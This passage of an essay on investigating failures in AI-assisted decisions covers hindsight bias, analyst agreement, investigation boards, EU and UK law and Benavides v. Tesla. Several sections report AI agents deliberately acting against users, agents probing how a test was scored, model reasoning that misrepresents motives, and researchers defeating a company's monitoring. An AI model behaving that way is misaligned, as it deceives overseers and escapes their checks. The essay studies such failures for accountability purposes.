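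It is better to limit counterfactuals to what people knew and could do at the time. This rules out saying that the caseworker should have checked the payroll entries, because she could not see them. An investigator can say that she could have phoned the woman, since she had a telephone, but must add that nothing distinguished this file from the other 59 and that she had eight minutes for each. The claim that the managers could have kept the phone call is easier to defend, because the rule already existed and they chose to drop it.

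An investigator still has to judge what the person could have done, and Fischhoff's experiments with students showed that people who know an outcome are bad at imagining not knowing it. The investigator should therefore rely as much as possible on what the screen showed at the time, how the alert was worded, and what else was competing for the person's attention, rather than on imagination.

### What investigators look for, and where they stop

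An investigator's method also influences which causes are found. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes an investigation finds reflect these assumptions, and they typically become the problems the organisation then tries to fix.

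In the Tempe crash, for example, the timeline pointed to the operator, while the control diagram pointed to the people who relied on her.

The findings do not fully determine the remedies either, because an investigator has a budget, a deadline and a manager, just as the caseworker did. Lundberg and colleagues (2010) point out in *What you find is not always what you fix* that the organisational factors in modern accident models also affect the investigation itself, though people rarely apply the models that way.

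She also has to decide where to stop tracing back. The caseworker approved the file quickly because of a quota, which managers may have set because of a budget, which the council may have cut because of a national policy. No fact in the chain marks the end. In practice, an investigator may stop for any of these reasons:

- **She reaches a familiar explanation**, such as "human error", and it satisfies her. This favours whoever acted last.
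- **The evidence runs out.** This favours people who kept few records, such as the managers who set the quota without taking minutes.
- **She finds something the organisation knows how to fix.** This produces useful recommendations but can leave out causes that are expensive or politically awkward.
- **She reaches the limit of her brief.** An internal auditor may not be allowed to examine the council, and the anti-corruption agency in Australia had to concentrate on six people.

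A more suitable rule for finding lost chances to intervene is to keep tracing events back until another step finds no one who had the information, authority and means to change what followed. Applying this rule still takes judgement, because almost any legislature could have passed a different law. The investigator should record where she stopped and why, then check whether going one step further changes her answer. In the housing case, stopping at the caseworker gives a very different answer from stopping at the quota.

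### Would another analyst reach the same result?

If two competent analysts describe different failures from the same records, a reader can't put much trust in either account. Their agreement depends partly on how much choice the method leaves them. AcciMap gives analysts levels and arrows but no fixed list of causes. HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is a checklist that sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and organisational influences. Two analysts using HFACS should therefore find it easier to reach the same answer, though that answer may leave out something that fits none of the checklist's categories.

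A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading, because analysts will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases in which two analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each analyst attributes 80 of 100 causes to operators and 20 to the organisation. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

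If analysts start with the same list of causes, even a kappa near 1 shows only that they classify those causes alike. They might have found different causes if they had searched the records themselves. Finding causes is harder than classifying them, and an investigator of an AI-assisted decision has to do both.

No one has yet shown either kind of agreement for the newer AI methods, because no second analyst analysed the published PHASE or TRACE cases from scratch. Even a single analyst can be inconsistent. When Canale and Soulis had an AI model diagnose the same failures twice, its two sets of diagnoses differed.

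Two analysts can also agree and be wrong, especially if they use the same method or the same incomplete records. Disagreement can be more informative. For instance, METR interpreted the agents' motives differently, which showed where OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack needed correcting.

### People's accounts of their own reasons

Interviews can fill gaps that logs leave, but memory is subject to hindsight too. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they were asked to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. A caseworker who tells an investigator that the housing file "looked odd" may sincerely remember a doubt she never had. People also have reasons to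 protect themselves or a colleague. In Tempe, the tablet's log contradicted what the operator said she had been doing.

An AI agent's written reasoning can also misrepresent why it acted, according to *Model Incrimination*, a study of whether malign intent lies behind a model's troubling behaviour. The study still treats this reasoning as a rich source of hypotheses. The researchers built six environments in which models misbehave, read the reasoning for possible causes, then changed the environment to see whether the behaviour changed. Because nobody has the true answer to check against, they rely on several independent experiments supporting the same conclusion.

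An investigator can check a person's account in a similar way. If the caseworker says she approved the file because of the quota, the investigator can check whether approvals became faster when the quota came in and whether offices without one rejected more recommendations. But the investigator can't rerun that morning's decision, so the evidence will be weaker than that from a repeated experiment.

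### When the organisation controls the inquiry

The organisation under investigation usually holds the records, employs the witnesses and knows the system best. It can therefore investigate faster than an outsider, and it may have good reasons to keep some details secret, but it also has a stake in the findings. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports critics' complaint that AI companies have too much control because they largely investigate and report such breaches themselves.

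Inviting outsiders only partly solves this. METR had good access to the agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. In a piece covered by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Senator Blumenthal has asked the company in a letter whether it restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information.

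On 28 July 2026, four weeks before it published its findings on the attack, METR had described what a fuller inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. They would then look for the root cause, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would address that.

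Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR would allow narrower early inquiries to publish the basic facts sooner.

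Most of this concerns why the models misbehaved. To identify lost chances to intervene, an investigator would also have to find out what the company's staff knew and decided, which might come out in interviews but would not be in the training data.

### A standing investigation board

Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would partly achieve this.

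Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, its five members could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings. They would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 18 November, would instead put a board inside CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That board would need a majority vote to start an investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would have no enforcement powers and would not assign civil or criminal liability.

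Separating fact-finding from liability, as the NTSB does, may make witnesses more willing to talk. But both bills are about cyber incidents. Neither would obviously cover a welfare office that wrongly stopped someone's benefit, and a series of small errors like the one in the housing case might never seem serious enough for a national board. An ombudsman or auditor would still have to investigate such cases.

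Cost is a reasonable objection to such investigations. METR's narrow inquiry took about $400,000 worth of AI model use to study roughly a week of activity, and the Robodebt Commission had to obtain almost a million documents. A board could afford this for only a few incidents, so it would need to choose them carefully. Near-miss reports could help by showing which kinds of failure keep recurring.

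Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an investigator may need to see unreleased models, personal data and unfixed security weaknesses, and every additional copy could leak. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The ROOT CAUSE Act would set rules for protecting sensitive material. If the board also has to say what kind of information it has withheld, such rules seem better than letting the company under investigation decide what to remove, as OpenAI could with METR's report.

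### Safeguards for the analyst

Hiding the outcome from some analysts has the best experimental support, because Fischhoff found that telling people to ignore it hardly worked. Opening an investigation reveals that something went wrong, so the analysts need a mixture of cases that went well and cases that went badly. In the housing inquiry, a colleague could read all sixty files from that day as the caseworker saw them and mark those she would have questioned. If she doesn't mark the woman's file either, the problem was probably less obvious than it looks now. Canale and Soulis mixed failed and successful runs in a similar way, and one AI model did worse at preventing failures live than at repairing them afterwards. Neither result shows that blinding improves real investigations. An analyst who doesn't know the outcome also cannot trace the harm, so someone else has to do that.

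Comparing the case with similar ones that went well also guards against blaming the outcome on something they all had in common. If the caseworker spent under five minutes on each of the sixty files, her speed does not by itself explain why this one went wrong, although it may have removed a chance to catch the error. Successful cases can also show what protected people. In Allegheny County, for example, hotline workers could hear the call and look up the family's records when a score was wrong. The comparison has to include ordinary cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but a collection of failures can't show how often the same warning signs appeared and nothing went wrong.

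An investigator who fixes her criteria beforehand will find it harder to adjust the standard to suit the outcome. Before reading the caseworker's file, she could decide how many minutes a proper review takes and which documents a reviewer needs. The argument for this is mainly logical. The study of investigation manuals gives a reason for caution, because criteria chosen too early also determine what she will find. She should be free to change them, as long as she records what she changed and why.

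She can also grade the evidence for each point instead of giving one verdict on the whole chain. Some claims from the cases above would get very different grades:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Tempe operator looked up about one second before impact | Video and the car's log, examined by an independent agency | Strong |
| OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored | About 1,300 transcripts, which outside investigators read largely with the help of a model that took part | Moderate |
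| The leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the message board | OpenAI's own account | Weak until someone outside sees their messages |
| The housing caseworker would have noticed the double payment if the screen had shown it | Tests with other caseworkers | Moderate for caseworkers in general, weak for her |

Grades depend on judgement too, so two people should assign them separately and compare the results. Grades help a court or an ombudsman see which claims need more evidence before relying on them. For instance, OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the July attack rests on the company's own test. In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it is a good reason to keep the grade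 low until someone independent repeats the test.

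## Who answers when the last person could not have intervened?

If the evidence shows that the housing caseworker could not have caught the error, she is not responsible for failing to catch it. The woman who lost her flat still needs to know who owes her an explanation, and perhaps money. Ethics and law both offer partial answers, and the answer is often someone who made a choice long before the caseworker received the woman's file.

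### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Responsibility for a drunk driver's crash traces back to his choice to drink. The same reasoning applies when one person takes away another's capacity to act. If a manager's quota left the caseworker unable to check a file, responsibility for the missed error can pass to the manager, provided he could have foreseen that the quota would have this effect.

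Suppose that in the housing case the payroll entries had been on the screen, but the caseworker was too exhausted to take them in. The woman's file was the caseworker's fifty-eighth that day. Responsibility traces back to the caseworker's own choice if she was exhausted from a night job she had secretly taken, but to the manager if she was exhausted from reviewing sixty files a day for months. The office's log would look the same in both cases.

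The manager could reply that he had never heard of this woman and could not have predicted that her employer would pay her late. Philosophers have argued about how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often can't foresee where their earlier choices will lead. He imagined a boy who deliberately makes himself obnoxious to become popular and who, as an adult, lays off his staff cruelly, though he could not have foreseen the layoffs as a teenager. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that the boy only had to foresee that he would treat people badly, not which people or when. By that standard, the manager only had to foresee that tired caseworkers would approve some wrong recommendations and that some recipients would lose money.

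Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough, since every manager knows that staff make mistakes. An investigator should look for evidence that made the particular loss predictable. For example, if a trial had shown that a proper check took fifteen minutes, the manager could have worked out that sixty checks would take fifteen hours.

The manager may also have had no money for more staff, in which case the investigator can ask the six questions about him too. If he could not lower the quota but could have warned the council that its human review no longer worked, he is responsible for keeping quiet rather than for the quota. Similarly, if the caseworker knew that she was approving files without reading them and could safely have told someone, she is responsible for not telling anyone, even though she could not have judged the file properly. Responsibility is not a fixed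 amount, so finding the manager responsible does not automatically reduce hers.

### Taking back control

Some systems let a person take over completely. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that she is then responsible for what follows only to the extent that she has really regained the capacity to decide. Otherwise, responsibility remains shared with the developers, the deployers and whoever authorised the system's use. Without this condition, they point out, a design that wore down someone's ability could then make her responsible for the result, creating a moral crumple zone.

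They distinguish between a person's attention at that moment and her underlying skill, either of which she may have lost. Her attention can recover if the system stops producing output long enough for her to think. The skill may have faded over months or years, and takes practice to rebuild. A pause might therefore help a doctor who has been approving recommendations all night, but it would do little for one who has not made the judgement unaided for two years, even if the screen showed that she was now in full control.

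The argument is useful to an investigator because it requires her to examine the handover instead of assuming that control passed when someone pressed a button. Margondai and colleagues want inquiries to hold the nearest person responsible only after checking whether the conditions for taking over existed. But their paper is theoretical, and they accept that nobody has yet worked out how to measure whether capacity has returned. The condition could also excuse too much. A doctor who knows her skill has faded but takes over anyway, when a capable colleague is available, has made a new choice for which she can be responsible.

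### How people divide the blame

Jurors and newspaper readers don't necessarily follow these principles. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

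A reviewer's disagreement with the software also affects how people judge her. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a description of a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. These are the shares who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

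| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

More participants sided against the radiologist when she had disagreed with a correct AI than when she had used no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share did not differ significantly from the share with no AI. A radiologist who expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to go along with the AI even when she doubts it. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, though the difference was not large in every comparison. They read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial. The study also did not ask about the AI's maker, so it does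 not show how participants would have divided the fault between the maker and the radiologist.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors had to decide whom to hold responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Holding her responsible was not arbitrary, because she had a real chance to brake. But the people who had removed the second operator and suppressed the emergency braking faced no charges.

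Mukherjee and Chang warn that liability may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. They propose that courts draw a causal graph of the developers, deployers, users and AI systems involved, and examine how each system pursued goals, made predictions and incorporated safeguards. Courts would use the system's behaviour as evidence of human fault, without treating the AI as a legal person. This could help a court identify a developer who left out a safeguard, but it would be less useful for identifying a manager who set an impossible quota, because the quota would not be visible in the AI's behaviour.

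### When the score is the decision

European data protection law provides a different way to look beyond the last person involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from making decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company can try to avoid the rule by pointing to a person who made the final decision.

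In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

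The court therefore treated the scoring, one step earlier, as the decision. To help establish whether a lender draws strongly on a score, an investigator can check how often the lender's decisions differ from what the score suggests. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases involving consumer loans. Override rates are poor evidence of whether reviewers judged well, but they are much better evidence of the score's influence, which is what matters for this legal question.

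The judgment helps less in the housing case. The welfare office runs the software itself, so there is no separate agency to hold responsible for the score. The question is whether the caseworker's approval was enough to make the decision more than solely automated. The EU and the UK now approach this differently:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Whether the decision is "solely" automated | Whether there is "meaningful human involvement" |
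| What counts | Regulators' guidance asks for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data | The law requires the organisation to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling |
| If nobody was meaningfully involved | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | The decision is usually lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data |

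The UK test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

The caseworker would probably fail the EU test, since she could not see the payroll entries and so could not have considered all the relevant data. She would have a weak case under the UK test too. An EU office would then need a law that authorised the automated decision and protected recipients, while a UK office might be able to continue without caseworkers if it gave recipients a proper way to object. The EU office may therefore have a stronger motive to keep a reviewer who only clicks "approve", because it has more need of her as a legal defence.

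### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Four of its articles help to locate responsibility, besides the logging duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
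| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

If the software can't show a caseworker the payroll entries, the provider appears responsible under Article 14. If it can show them but the office switched that screen off, the office appears responsible under Article 26. Likewise, an office that requires a supervisor's signature for every override may not have given its caseworkers the necessary authority. These duties make it harder to argue that a reviewer was responsible merely because she was there.

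Under Article 73, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help an investigator rerun the version that caused the harm. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, but a single mistaken benefit decision might not.

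Article 86 would let the housing recipient ask what part the software played. An answer that only listed her income as the main factor would not be enough, because the article also covers the AI's role in the decision-making procedure. It is less clear whether the office would have to tell her how long the caseworker spent on the file or what the screen left out.

None of this would help her yet. The Omnibus, an EU law that amended the Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, credit and hiring. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not appear to cover directly. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among the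 postponed provisions, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would face a serious objection. Transitional rules also apply to older systems, so an investigator needs to check when the deployer started using the software as well as the date of the decision.

### Making the provider disclose its evidence

An injured person can claim damages from a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

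Proving that a product was defective is difficult when the manufacturer holds the evidence. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

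In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would still face excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It therefore has a reason to keep good records, because losing them could leave it without the evidence to defend itself.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data, but not purely financial loss. The hospital patient who bled internally might have a claim against the software's maker, but the woman who lost her benefit and then her flat probably would not, unless she could prove psychological harm. The directive also does not make the welfare office liable for its quota. She would have to rely on national law for that, since the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal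 that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party helped cause the damage, though it may be able to recover money from that third party afterwards. This would matter if a case like *Benavides v. Tesla* arose in the EU.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

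The court nearly did not get the data showing what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla moments after the impact and marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' side that it did not have the data. In 2024, the victims' lawyers recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker they had hired took only minutes to find the data in a copy of the computer's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

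Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers testified that someone had probably deleted the central copy. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy". The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay for recovering the data. Under the EU directive, the claimants could have asked the court to presume a defect if Tesla had failed to obey a disclosure order.

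The recovered data and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) make it possible to estimate when the chances to act arose. At a constant 62 mph, the car covered about 91 feet a second:

| What was possible or happened | Distance from the Tahoe or junction | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction, if he had looked up | At least 1,000 feet | About 11 seconds |
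| The car's collision warning system could detect obstacles, according to the manual | Up to 525 feet | About 5.8 seconds |
| The car detected a vehicle | About 170 feet | About 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot shut off and showed a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The car detected a pedestrian | About 116 feet | About 1.3 seconds |

The car gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla argued that the video showed how much time an attentive driver would have had, while the victims' lawyers argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee. Both arguments have some force. McGee had the information within easy reach and the authority, time and means to brake, so he was not a moral crumple zone. But once he was looking at the floor, a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact was only a nominal intervention point.

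The better chances to change the outcome came earlier. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using the system. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. It also let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers more effectively.

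It is harder to show that a longer lockout would have saved Benavides Leon. One of the claimants' experts thought that the changes in a later Tesla recall, had they already been in place, would "probably" have led to McGee's suspension from Autopilot before that day. She accepted that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that claiming otherwise was speculative. A driver who has to steer may be less willing to search the floor for a phone, but nobody can test whether McGee would have been. He was also pressing the accelerator, and about a minute earlier the display had shown a warning that the car would not brake while he did so.

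Tesla tried to show by re-enactment that no car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash. The court excluded tests in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because the conditions were too different from those of the crash. It admitted night tests at about 60 mph against the side of a vehicle, even though the test cars' driver-assistance systems were off. The two sides disagreed about which of these systems had been active in McGee's car, and therefore about what a faithful re-enactment would be.

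The judge let the case go to trial because there was enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and its share of the compensation.

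Those percentages do not measure how much each of them caused. Nobody can derive 33% from the video, and a different jury could have chosen another figure on the same evidence. The verdict doesn't show which earlier failure the jury gave the most weight. A comment from Marquette University Law School infers that the jury accepted two theories of defect: Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and it had not done enough to keep drivers attentive.

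The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November the company was urging the federal appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash. The victims' side maintains that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's reputation had misled the driver. If the appeal succeeds, the facts about the lockouts will remain, but the case will be much weaker support for holding a provider liable for them.

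### Does liability protect the chance to intervene?

After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the verdict would discourage new safety features, because any such feature might embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. Business groups made a similar argument to the appeals court (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers who represent injured people replied that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). All of them have a stake in the dispute, and a single verdict can't settle whether liability makes products safer.

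The effect probably depends on what a company has to do to avoid paying. Tesla would have had a reason to build a better lockout if it could have avoided liability by locking out a driver after repeated warnings, but little reason to do so if a line in the manual telling drivers to pay attention were enough. The victims' expert proposed disabling the steering function for a week after three forced lockouts. That would preserve a chance to intervene, although some drivers would find it annoying and others might buy a different car.

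A cheaper option for a welfare office is to add a second caseworker who also sees only the recommendation and the risk score. The office can then tell a court that two people reviewed every file, and both could be blamed for an error that neither could have caught. Liability rules that give an organisation credit for the number of its reviewers therefore encourage ineffective review.

Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by crediting an organisation for a reviewer only if it can show that she could catch errors. Green has asked agencies for similar evidence before they adopt an algorithm. The office could, for instance, mix files with known mistakes into her work and record how many she found. Such tests cost money, and a small office might drop its reviewers instead. Where the law allows that, dropping them could still be an improvement if the office spent the savings on an appeal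 officer who answered within a week, compared with the eleven weeks the woman in the housing case waited.
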